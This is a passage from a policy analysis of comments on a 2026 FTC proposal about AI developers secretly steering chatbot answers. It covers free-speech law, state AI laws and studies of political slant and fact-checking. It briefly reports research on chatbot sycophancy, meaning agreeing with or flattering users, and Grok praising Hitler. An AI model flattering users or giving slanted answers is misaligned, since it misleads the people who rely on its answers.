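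TechFreedom traces the Commission's figure about unchecked answers to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report. Anthropic found that 8.7 per cent of users checked facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. TechFreedom says the others may simply have been busy or lazy.

Under a rule proposed in June 2026, companies that sell language models to the government would have to promise a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters to consumers, because a company chose to advertise it. TechFreedom also argues that this presumption makes no sense when the government has demanded the claim. If the presumption still applied, one agency could require a company to promise neutrality and the FTC could sue it for breaking the promise.

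TechFreedom's argument about motive is less convincing. The Commission wrote that a company's reasons for deceiving consumers are irrelevant, and TechFreedom replied that speech cannot be commercial without an economic motive. But a developer that sells subscriptions has an economic motive for advertising them, even if it secretly slants the product to serve a political cause.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Its lawyers argue that nobody can reliably separate facts from opinions on political subjects. For them, stating that Ronald Reagan was the fortieth president is easy, but explaining why he won is much harder. A chatbot might mention stagflation, the Iran hostage crisis or a weak opponent, and the lawyers ask which answers would reveal an ideological bias.

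They also point out that states enforce their own laws against deceptive practices. If the FTC can treat a hidden slant as deception, California might do the same and reach the opposite conclusion about which chatbots are slanted. A company would then have to satisfy the FTC and up to fifty states. The firm thinks a future administration could use the federal policy the same way, perhaps to punish answers that emphasise the benefits of free markets.

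The Washington Legal Foundation also doubts that disclosure would help. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, and businesses have put them on so many products that most people ignore them. AI companies might likewise put a standard notice about hidden aims on every chatbot to avoid trouble with the FTC, and users would not learn which chatbots were actually slanted. But the Commission says a notice must change what users believe, so a standard warning might not protect the company.

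The firm would prefer the federal government to join First Amendment lawsuits against state laws, and gives xAI's case against Colorado as an example. The Justice Department joined that case, but its own argument was about equal protection.

Two non-partisan groups that are not on the right also object on free-speech grounds. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, warned in its press release (2026) that the FTC would become an arbiter of truth and that the draft leaves "ideological objectives" undefined. A lawyer for FIRE, the other group, compares the design of an AI system to editing. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), also raise the First Amendment.

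### Why the design of a chatbot may be protected speech

The First Amendment argument starts from the claim that a developer is speaking, or at least editing, when it designs a chatbot. Developers choose the training material, decide how a model should handle disputed subjects and reject some kinds of answer. Cato gives the example of OpenAI, which changed a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had to judge what tone an answer should have, much as a magazine editor does.

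The critics rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. Texas said it wanted to correct a bias against conservatives. The Court answered that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for its main feed, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. The critics reason that the FTC may not rebalance answers from a company's own chatbot if Texas may not rebalance a feed of other people's posts.

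ICLE also relies on cases about search engines. In 2014 a federal court in New York considered a claim that the Chinese company Baidu had censored pro-democracy material in its search results. The court held that applying the state's public-accommodations law, which prohibits discrimination by businesses open to the public, would conflict with Baidu's editorial discretion. Under that ruling, even a heavily political selection of results can be protected. But the claim was not about false advertising, so the court did not have to decide what would happen if Baidu had promised neutral results.

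The First Amendment can also protect software that is entertainment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The Court held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and that the government can't restrict them merely because it dislikes their content. This supports R Street's comparison between chatbots and games. ICLE cites *Brown* to argue that people who play games or question chatbots have their own right to receive speech. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that cautious companies might make their chatbots so bland that users who want a provocative answer could no longer get one.

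The First Amendment can protect false speech too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law under which a man had been convicted of lying about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. The main opinion rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements. ICLE concludes that the FTC could not punish a chatbot's answer simply because it was wrong.

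The weakest point in the argument is that the Supreme Court has not decided how any of this applies to AI. Sayyed notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in her separate opinion in *Moody*, was unsure whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to a language model.

But her doubt may not help the FTC much. The July proposal is about developers who deliberately train a model to favour an ideological aim. That is clearly a human choice, so it is the conduct that looks most like editing. A slant that nobody intended might have less constitutional protection, but the Commission does not call that steering.

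### The FTC's best reply

Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less First Amendment protection than political speech, and the government may prohibit it when it is false or misleading. ICLE and Sayyed both accept this. The FTC can therefore argue that a developer is free to make a progressive or conservative chatbot, but not to sell either one under a false description.

Szóka and colleagues discuss two cases that show how this can work. In *Rodale Press* (1967), the Commission challenged advertisements for a health encyclopedia that supposedly answered any health problem, but said it was not challenging the truth of the book. In *Agora Financial* (2020), a federal court refused to decide whether the advice in a book about diabetes worked, but found two false claims in the advertising. The publisher had said that the programme did not involve changing one's diet, when part of it was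 about doing so. It had also said that science had proved the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had tested it.

TechFreedom thinks these cases are very different from the July proposal because they involved health claims that were easy to check. An AI company could make a checkable claim too. Suppose it advertises that it never trains its chatbot to favour a political party, but its written training instructions tell staff to do so. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding which party was right. Sayyed would allow a case like this, since he wants to limit the theory to matters such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or used the stated sources.

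A claim to be "truth-seeking" is much harder for the FTC to judge. Either the phrase is too vague to test, or the FTC has to decide what the truth is. TechFreedom says the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". TechFreedom's statement is too broad when applied to the written training instructions, but it describes most disputes over a slogan like xAI's well.

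The Commission's second reply is that a company can always disclose its aims. TechFreedom and the Washington Legal Foundation answer that requiring this disclosure would violate the company's right not to speak. The Supreme Court lets the government require factual and uncontroversial information about a product, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it refused to extend that rule to the abortion notices California required of pregnancy centres. TechFreedom argues that political bias in AI is also controversial, and that a company may honestly believe its editorial choices produce better answers. Such a company, it argues, should not have to tell customers that its chatbot isn't designed to give the best answer possible.

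A company that has advertised neutrality has a weaker objection, because it can stop making the claim. A company that has said nothing about politics has no claim to withdraw, so under the Commission's theory of an implied promise it must either change the chatbot or publish a notice, which makes the notice close to compulsory. Sayyed would solve this by letting companies describe their aims factually and in their own words, but he notes that the draft does not guarantee this would be enough.

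Selective enforcement could weaken both replies. Sayyed observes that the Commission's examples of deception all involve progressive aims such as "equity", but that it exempts cybersecurity limits and some safety refusals without analysing what consumers expect. Yet a user who gets an undisclosed refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. A judge might conclude that the FTC was using advertising law to punish a viewpoint.

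The Commission barely discusses its own constitutional limits, though it applies the First Amendment to the states. In a footnote that ICLE quotes, it writes that a law restricting truthful speech because the speech might lead someone else to commit disparate-impact discrimination "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". It then sets the subject aside as separate from the FTC Act.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what counts as a company's promise. If the FTC must find a specific claim and can check it against the company's own decisions, it has a conventional advertising case. America First Legal goes much further and reads a promise of political neutrality into general advertising about usefulness and reliability. To enforce that promise, the FTC would have to decide which answers are neutral.

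## Comments from civil-rights, consumer and digital-rights groups and state attorneys general

In at least eight comments, civil-rights, consumer and digital-rights groups asked the FTC to abandon the July proposal, and state attorneys general asked the same in a letter. Most of these critics agree with the free-market groups that federal officials should not judge AI answers, but they defend the state AI laws that the free-market groups dislike. Several also argue that correcting bias makes a system more accurate.

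### When correcting bias improves accuracy

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which represents low-income consumers and specialises in credit, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and adopt stronger consumer protections. It objects that the Commission seems to treat any attempt to "debias" a system, by reducing errors that disadvantage a particular group, as a way of slipping ideology into it. NCLC says debiasing "makes systems more accurate, not less".

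Suppose, for example, that a bank has rarely lent in one district, and a developer trains a model on the bank's past borrowers to predict who will repay. The model learns that people who have held a mortgage are safer borrowers, which is true of most people in the records. But many reliable people in the district have only ever rented, so the model scores them too low. Out of 1,000 applicants from the district, it rejects 300 who would have repaid. The developer notices the pattern, adds records of rent payments and retrains the model. It now wrongly rejects only 100, and defaults do not rise. The model is fairer to the district because it makes fewer mistakes.

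NCLC's claim is too general, though. Suppose the district's approval rate is still below the city average, and the developer adds points to the score of every applicant from the district until the rates match. Some of the extra borrowers would default, and the model would predict repayment less well. This is closer to what the Commission means by suppressing accuracy for "so-called 'equity'". But disparate-impact law does not usually require such an adjustment. Courts have generally let a lender keep a criterion that its business needs, unless an alternative would work as well and do less harm to the group.

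The Commission's definition of steering already distinguishes these changes, because it covers a developer who deliberately makes the output worse to serve another aim, while adding rent records improves the output. But the Commission never says that this kind of correction is safe.

The ACLU's comment (2026) asks the FTC not to adopt the draft and cites a real example from hiring. A LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. An employer who relied on it could have missed the best candidates.

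The FTC itself has treated bias as a failure of accuracy. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC recalls the agency's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the accuracy of the system's matches and said the harm fell especially on women and on Black, Asian and Latino customers.

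### Why companies might stop testing for bias

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, in a comment that eight other organisations signed, including NCLC, Common Cause and the Legal Defense Fund. Its strongest argument is that the proposal would make it risky for businesses to obey state civil-rights laws, which they normally assume is safe. If the FTC might treat changes made to comply with those laws as deceptive, a business has to weigh the risk of a federal case against the risk of a state one. The groups expect some companies to "roll back compliance".

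The July proposal could do the most harm to testing for discrimination. NCLC points out that federal lending rules encourage creditors to test their own systems. Under the proposal, the FTC could use such a test as evidence, because its theory depends on intent. A developer that finds a disparity, changes its model and records the reason has documented a deliberate design decision. A cautious company could conclude that it is safer not to test, because it would not have steered the model, even though the model it sells may be more biased. None of these comments cites a company that has stopped testing, so this remains a prediction.

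The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant-screening tool that approves white applicants but rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. It says the Commission's reasoning leads to the "bizarre conclusion" that fixing the tool would be deceptive. This overstates the proposal, because treating similar applicants alike doesn't necessarily make the tool less accurate.

But the draft mainly addresses people who ask an AI system a question. The applicant in this example never uses the tool and may not know it exists, although she has more at stake than the landlord who uses it. The ACLU notes that the FTC has long counted people in her position as consumers, including workers whom an employer evaluates with AI. If she is a consumer, the agency would have to explain how a correction that makes the tool assess her more fairly deceives her.

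The FTC's main answer is disclosure. In the summary that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the Commission writes that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by truthfully describing its model's aims. Disclosure looks manageable for the loan model, because the developer can tell the bank that it tested for disparities and added rent records. Some risk remains, because the FTC says only "may" and would judge afterwards whether the notice was prominent enough. The Lawyers' Committee adds that companies cannot tell which objectives the agency considers "unexpected".

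### What consumers expect from an AI company

EPIC, which asked the FTC to "rescind" the statement, argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law. Someone who applies for an apartment assumes that the screening company obeys civil-rights law, so a change the company makes to comply with that law would not mislead the applicant.

The ACLU reaches the same conclusion from the Commission's exception for content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. It argues that unlawful discrimination in hiring or housing has no such protection, so consumers would not expect an AI system to produce it. This is a good answer when a developer removes unlawful discrimination, but a weaker one when a nervous developer overcorrects, which the Commission predicts will happen.

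EPIC and NCLC both cite a poll from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, another signatory of the Lawyers' Committee's comment. In the poll, 75 per cent of people wanted companies to prove that AI systems used for housing, loans and jobs do not discriminate. The poll measured what people want from companies, which may differ from what they assume when they use a product.

NCLC also disputes the Commission's evidence that consumers trust AI. The Commission relies on Anthropic's finding that few users check answers. NCLC points out that the researchers could track only 11 of the 24 habits they associated with careful use, so they would have missed a user who ran the code a chatbot had written or showed a draft to a colleague. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 76 per cent of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

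The poll weakens the Commission's argument less than NCLC thinks. The Commission claims that people trust an AI system to be *designed* to answer their question, and they can do so while still expecting mistakes. A driver may know that a navigation app often picks a slow road without suspecting that it is designed to send her past a particular shop. To prove its claim, the FTC would need to ask users about hidden aims, and it cites no survey that did so.

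EPIC then uses Section 5 to argue against the Commission that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice. It says that people who lose a home or a job suffer a substantial injury, that they can't avoid it because they don't choose the screening software, and that no benefit outweighs it. The FTC brought cases of this kind under Biden, including one in 2022 against a group of car dealers that it accused of charging Black and Latino buyers more. In its July proposal, the Commission takes no position on unfairness, so it doesn't answer EPIC's argument.

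EPIC writes that the Commission considers compliance with state law a deceptive act, but the Commission says in the proposal only that compliance does not excuse deception.

### Pressure on what chatbots may say

EPIC makes no free-speech argument, but free speech is central to other digital-rights groups' comments. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) ask the FTC to imagine applying the same policy to newspapers, which claim to report the truth and whose readers rely on that claim. They argue that, under the Commission's reasoning, a newspaper with an undisclosed political aim would have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer that satisfied the government.

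They also argue that the Commission has reversed the usual remedy for false advertising. A company that makes a false claim about its product normally has to stop making the claim. Under the proposal, it would have to either redesign the product to fit the Commission's reading of the claim or publish a notice. This criticism is strongest for a company that never advertised neutrality and so has no claim to withdraw.

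The three groups fear that the FTC could change chatbots without winning a case. An investigation is expensive, and the Commission admits it can't say exactly where bias begins. They expect this pressure to fall mainly on companies Trump dislikes. Trump has called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. By contrast, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million shortly after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

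The groups predict similar favouritism among states. Thirty states, many of them conservative, have laws on deepfakes in elections. A company might have to alter its system's output to comply with those laws too, but the groups doubt that the FTC would object to a deepfake law from Texas or Florida.

Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, likewise call the proposal viewpoint discrimination and ask the FTC to withdraw it. They quote Ferguson's 2024 warning, made when he was still an ordinary commissioner, that the agency should not become the country's general AI regulator: "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone." He could reply that the July proposal only applies an old law to false promises, but that is harder to argue when every AI product supposedly makes the promise.

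Free Press's lawyers also criticise Grok at length, for errors about election deadlines and for repeating Musk's views on South Africa. But they say the FTC should not use the proposal against Grok either, because that would raise the same constitutional problem. Their free-speech argument is more credible because they apply it to a chatbot they plainly dislike.

However, they misread the "historical injustices" example, much as Truthout did. The example is about secret distortion, but they ask how telling a user about slavery could deceive anyone.

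The ACLU accepts that the First Amendment protects the editorial choices developers make when they decide how a chatbot should talk about violence or politics. But it says the protection does not extend to AI used to choose tenants or employees. Rejecting a job applicant is an employer's action, and a state can regulate it whether or not the employer uses a computer. The ACLU can therefore oppose federal control over a chatbot's political answers and still support state rules for hiring tools.

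The Commission again responds to concerns about speech by saying that companies may disclose their aims. Public Knowledge and its partners call this "cold comfort" because, like TechFreedom, they think the government is not allowed to compel such disclosure.

They would rather have companies publish facts, perhaps in a standard "model card" similar to a nutrition label. They also suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions for their chatbots. These instructions already exist, so publishing them would not require a company to describe its own ideology. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 per cent of participants supported some transparency of this kind.

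This would expose a crude instruction to favour one party, but not necessarily a slant that the developer builds in through training, as in the Commission's main example. Users would also need to know about the training, which is much harder to summarise on a label.

### The charge that the FTC invented the conflict

In *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Its programme manager Karina Montoya said the proposal "invents a legal conflict that doesn't exist" and makes it harder for states to hold AI companies accountable.

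The joint comment from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF supports this charge by pointing to the notices and the limits on liability in Colorado's revised law, neither of which requires a company to lie. It adds that the audits and tests in other state laws, which also don't require lying, can reveal whether a product works as its maker claims.

The Commission responds that the revised act still exposes AI companies to the same kind of liability as the original, Spencer Fane reports. But the risk of liability does not require companies to deceive anyone.

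EPIC also disputes that states are rushing to impose an ideology on AI. It counts about 1,400 AI bills introduced in 2026, but says that more than 80 per cent of such bills do not pass. Most deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes, school computing lessons or chatbots for children. The R Street Institute used a similar count as evidence of a burden on companies. Neither count is much help in judging the proposal, because both include bills, such as those on school lessons, that do not conflict with Section 5.

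Public Knowledge and its partners also cite a precedent from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on internet freedom and said it was "not adopting rules". In 2008, after a complaint from Public Knowledge and Free Press, it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The precedent is more useful against the preemption argument than against a deception case, because Section 5 already lets the FTC sue companies that deceive their customers.

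The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asks the FTC to withdraw the draft statement, mainly on institutional grounds. It argues that only Congress can decide when an agency may override state law, and it worries that courts might rely on the statement even though it is non-binding. It also wants Ferguson to work with the administration and Congress to restore a bipartisan commission, an issue the draft does not address. The comment does not discuss whether correcting bias improves accuracy.

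The federation would rather the FTC pursue AI scams, fake advertisements and chatbots that pose as therapists. Ferguson could do this and still issue the statement, but the agency's staff and budget are limited. The three digital-rights groups add that losing a weak case could damage the FTC's reputation with judges and make companies more willing to fight it in court.

### The attorneys general's letter

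On 31 July the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), Andrea Joy Campbell, sent the FTC a letter on behalf of 20 states and the District of Columbia. Only 20 names appear among the signatures, because Minnesota is listed at the start but its attorney general's name is missing at the end. The signatories besides Campbell are:

- **West:** Kris Mayes (Arizona), Rob Bonta (California), Philip Weiser (Colorado), Anne Lopez (Hawaii), Aaron Ford (Nevada), Raúl Torrez (New Mexico), Dan Rayfield (Oregon) and Nick Brown (Washington).
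- **Midwest:** Kwame Raoul (Illinois) and Dana Nessel (Michigan).
- **East:** William Tong (Connecticut), Kathy Jennings (Delaware), Brian Schwalb (District of Columbia), Aaron Frey (Maine), Anthony Brown (Maryland), Jennifer Davenport (New Jersey), Letitia James (New York), Peter Neronha (Rhode Island) and Charity Clark (Vermont).

No Republican signed. Democratic governors appointed Lopez and Davenport, and the other eighteen are Democrats.

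Earlier letters defending state AI laws had support from both parties. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to ban such laws (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025). The next month, 23 attorneys general opposed the FCC's attempt to preempt state AI laws. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* lists Tennessee and Utah, which have Republican attorneys general, among the 23.

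Neither state joined the July letter. North Carolina and Wisconsin, which have Democratic attorneys general, also signed in December but not in July, so a missing signature doesn't prove support for the FTC. The letters' subjects may explain some of the difference. The November letter emphasised scams, deepfakes and harm to children, while the July letter also defends efforts to prevent discriminatory results, an issue on which the parties disagree more.

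The attorneys general ask the FTC not to adopt the statement and to propose a revised one. They agree with the Commission that consumers value accurate answers and rely on AI companies' public claims. They also accept that companies may have to answer for those claims in court. But they object to the idea that Section 5 lets the FTC preempt state law.

The attorneys general argue that only Congress, by changing the law, or a court, by interpreting it, can decide that a federal law displaces a state one. Congress has done this explicitly in the federal law on cigarette labels, which barred states from adding their own health-based rules on advertising. The FTC Act has no such provision, as the Commission concedes. The attorneys general also enforce their own states' laws against deceptive practices, which have operated alongside the FTC Act for decades. Since Congress has not passed a general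 AI law, they say, displacing state rules would leave consumers with less protection.

The attorneys general say that none of their laws conflicts with federal law, so the Commission's general principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law doesn't address their objection. They also note that Colorado has replaced the law the Commission repeatedly cites, as the Commission acknowledges.

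In their letter, the attorneys general give the example of a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because they are old or because they are US citizens. They say that selling such a tool as a lawful way to screen applicants could itself be unfair or deceptive. They cite two federal settlements. In 2023, a tutoring company agreed to pay $365,000 after its software automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. In February 2026, Trump's Justice Department settled with a company over the exclusion of US workers. The attorneys general describe the second case as involving a screening tool, but the title of the department's announcement refers to AI-generated job advertisements.

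These cases weaken the suggestion that preventing discrimination is a hidden progressive aim. The Trump administration has itself enforced anti-discrimination law against a company that used AI, to protect American workers.

The attorneys general go too far when they say that no change companies make for legal or safety reasons reduces accuracy. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a chemical weapon gives a less complete answer, even if nearly everyone approves of the refusal. Their better point is that the Commission already accepts some deliberate limits, since it exempts cybersecurity measures and the blocking of clearly unprotected content, which would include child sexual abuse material. The Commission doesn't explain why obeying anti-discrimination law should surprise consumers more than these limits do.

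The attorneys general also want the FTC to be less forgiving of hallucinations, which the Commission exempts from its theory. They argue that developers may eventually be able to prevent many of these errors, so leaving them in could become a design choice. A company that knowingly ships an unreliable model might therefore face more legal risk under the attorneys general's approach than under the FTC's. Sayyed, the former FTC policy director, instead wants the agency to widen the exemption.

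Weiser has a particular interest in the outcome because he enforces the Colorado law that the FTC chose as its example. The letter is the clearest official response from the states. Stateline's July article quotes a lawyer and a consultant but no state officials. The lawyer, Tyler Thompson, expected states to turn to narrower subjects such as companion chatbots and data centres. The consultant, Noah Kenney, thought the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws would add to the FTC's pressure.

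### Agreement with free-market critics, and the dispute over state laws

Despite their political differences, some of these groups and some free-market critics say that the FTC has little evidence of what consumers believe, that no known state law requires deception, and that the agency should pursue specific false claims. Sayyed and the three digital-rights groups also argue that the disclosure option weakens the preemption argument, because a company that can tell users the truth can usually obey both federal and state law. Sayyed (2026) calls the option "an important analytical concession."

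Public Knowledge and its partners take some of their arguments from the other side of the debate. Their definition of jawboning comes from a Cato Institute paper, and their idea of a simple fact sheet for AI models comes partly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They also praise a bill by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, that would let people sue federal officials who pressure AI companies to change lawful speech.

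The two camps disagree most about state AI laws. The Cato Institute says the FTC "correctly sheds light on state laws' free speech issues" and counts Colorado's law among those with such issues. The ACLU regards rules for hiring and housing tools as ordinary regulation of business conduct. R Street wants the FTC to act against state laws that burden interstate commerce, whereas Open Markets and EPIC want states to keep regulating because Congress has not.

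The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that some state laws may be unwise or badly drafted, and they think the election deepfake laws raise serious free-speech questions. Cato could agree with them about those laws. But even if the FTC dropped its preemption argument, Cato would look for another way to challenge Colorado's rules on automated decisions, while the ACLU would want the state to be able to enforce them.

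## The evidence offered about slanted AI answers

Many Americans, including Democrats, think chatbots' answers to political questions lean left. Even if they are right, the FTC would have to show that a developer caused the lean on purpose, that users expect neutrality, and that the lean misleads them about something that matters to them. There is much less evidence on those three points, and little of what the Commission cites in the July proposal addresses them directly.

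### Marketing and personal advice

The Commission's evidence of what AI companies promise comes from the companies' own websites, and some of the quotations look different in context. For example, the Commission quotes OpenAI as "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Szóka and colleagues show in a footnote that the line comes from an article about why language models make things up. In the next sentence, OpenAI says that this problem "remains stubbornly hard to fully solve", so anyone who read the promise there would also have read the warning.

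The Commission also quotes Anthropic's statement that talking to its chatbot Claude should be like talking to "a brilliant friend". The statement describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a research article about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree too readily with their users. Anthropic reported that Claude mostly avoided sycophancy. It appeared in 9 per cent of conversations about personal decisions, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

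Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the companies' slogans differ. xAI offers "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". A user comparing them could reasonably expect Grok and Claude to handle a touchy subject differently, which makes it harder to infer that the whole industry makes the same promise. But users wouldn't learn from either slogan that a developer had built in a political aim.

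The Commission uses the same Anthropic research to show how much people rely on chatbots. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Using an automated classifier, it identified roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of those requests, followed by relationships and money.

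This is good evidence that people bring serious problems to a chatbot, but it has little to do with politics. Anthropic excluded questions that sought objective information or general opinions, so it would not have counted a student who asked Claude what caused the Civil War. Yet the Commission's "historical injustices" example is about that kind of factual question. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone followed the advice. In 22 per cent of the conversations about personal decisions, people mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources.

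Anthropic's article mentions a study in which the UK AI Security Institute found that people were very likely to follow AI advice, even when the stakes were high. This is better evidence for the Commission because it would support the claim that users trust chatbots, though it would not show what they believe about a developer's politics.

### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

The Commission says that consumers do no further fact-checking more than 90 per cent of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a column by Ted Ladd in *Forbes* on 5 March 2026. The column relied on Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) but changed its claim, and the Commission changed the claim again.

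| Source | Wording | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Checks facts and claims that matter": 8.7% | Conversations in which a user visibly checked something |
| *Forbes* headline, March 2026 | "91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI" | People |
| July proposal | "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time" | Occasions on which consumers accept an answer |

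To study how skilfully people work with Claude, Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, after removing greetings, test messages and small talk. It used a Claude model to check each conversation for eleven user habits, such as setting a clear goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. The model detected fact-checking in 8.7 per cent of the conversations.

Anthropic's figure counts conversations, not people. If a hundred users each had ten conversations and checked a fact in only one of them, every user would have checked a fact, but Anthropic's method would give a figure of 10 per cent. The Commission's phrase "of the time" is closer to the original than the *Forbes* headline. PPC Land's report on the proposal changed the unit back to users, and TechFreedom's comment, which criticises the Commission's use of the figure, also refers to users.

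The larger problem, as NCLC noted, is that Anthropic could see only what people typed into the chat. For *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic separately interviewed 129 people who had taken part in its training programme about how they judged Claude's answers. They usually checked the answers against something outside the chat, which the January analysis would have missed. People who sign up for training are probably more careful than most, so the interviews can't establish the true rate of checking.

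Some conversations also contain nothing to check, such as when a user asks for a birthday poem and then wants it shorter. Users don't seem entirely passive either, since in the same data they questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 per cent of conversations and pointed out missing context in 20.3 per cent.

The true rate of fact-checking may still be low. FDD, a national-security think tank, cites a Pew finding that people click on the sources in AI search summaries only 1 per cent of the time. But this figure has the same limitation as Anthropic's, because someone who doesn't click may trust the summary or may not care enough about the answer to look further.

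### No false advertisement and no deceived consumer

Critics such as Fentonmiller say the Commission has described a kind of deception but has not found an example of it. Public Knowledge and its partners add that the Commission cites no survey, no study of what consumers understand and no complaint data.

The FTC could win a case without producing a deceived consumer, but the lack of complaints is a more significant gap in its evidence. The agency collects reports from the public, though it wrote its theory of what consumers expect before issuing the press release that invited people to describe their experiences. If people haven't complained because they haven't noticed a slant, the Commission would need other evidence, such as a product test or a company's internal records.

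### What "accurate" means for a chatbot

A test of the product would need a standard of accuracy. Public Knowledge and its partners say accuracy is easy to define for a system that examines medical scans, because doctors can establish which patients had the disease, but harder to define for one that ranks job applicants. For language models, they call the concept "incoherent". Individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups think calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

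They explain that, in the narrowest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the patterns in the text it learned from. A model that repeats a popular myth from that text is accurate in this sense, even though what it says is false. Zweifel-Keegan finds a similar ambiguity in the July proposal, where accuracy could mean fidelity to the training data or could require the data itself to reflect reality.

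In a factual example from ZwillGen, a model may correctly answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The model's training data contains the names far more often in one order than in the other. Researchers described this "reversal curse" in 2023, and a chatbot can now avoid it by searching the web. The example shows that a wrong answer to a simple question can have an innocent explanation, and that accuracy is sometimes clear because a question has only one right answer.

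The firm's contested example was a prompt asking chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. The chatbots' longer lists differed more than their top threes. ChatGPT and Claude included Ronald Reagan further down, while Gemini left him out but included another Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower. There is no correct list to compare Gemini's with, though someone looking for bias could cite Reagan's absence.

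"Incoherent" is therefore too strong. The FTC could ask a chatbot a thousand questions with known answers, count the mistakes and check whether they favoured one party. But much political slant comes from which facts an answer includes, how much space it gives each side and which words it uses, and an answer can be slanted in all these ways without containing a false sentence.

ZwillGen also notes that chatbots tend to flatter people because people prefer answers that agree with them. A developer who trains a chatbot to disagree more often may therefore override what the user wanted in order to make the answer more accurate. Anthropic did much the same after its research on personal advice, when it used invented conversations about relationships to train newer models to resist pressure from users. The Commission would presumably approve because the aim was a better answer, but a user who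 wanted reassurance might not agree that it was better.

### Whether the answers lean

Researchers can study slant without deciding which answer is correct by asking people how slanted an answer seems. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected more than 180,000 judgments of the answers from about 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least.

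The most important result is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their perception might have reflected their own politics more than the chatbots' answers. But the study measures perception, and an answer can sound left-leaning because the evidence on that question supports the left's position. The researchers also chose the questions because they were political, so the study does not show how often ordinary users come across slanted answers.

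Anthropic used a different method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political viewpoints. A fair chatbot should put equal effort into both, so it fails if it writes three persuasive paragraphs for one side and a half-hearted summary for the other. A Claude model graded the answers as even-handed 97 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

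Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was grading its own product against its rivals', though it did not rank itself first. The small gaps between the top three don't mean much.

The two studies' results seem to conflict because they measure different things. A chatbot may argue equally well for and against gun control when asked to, and still sound left-leaning when someone asks whether gun control works. Its ability to argue both sides matters to a student preparing for a debate, while a slant in its direct answers matters to a voter who wants to know whether the policy works. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

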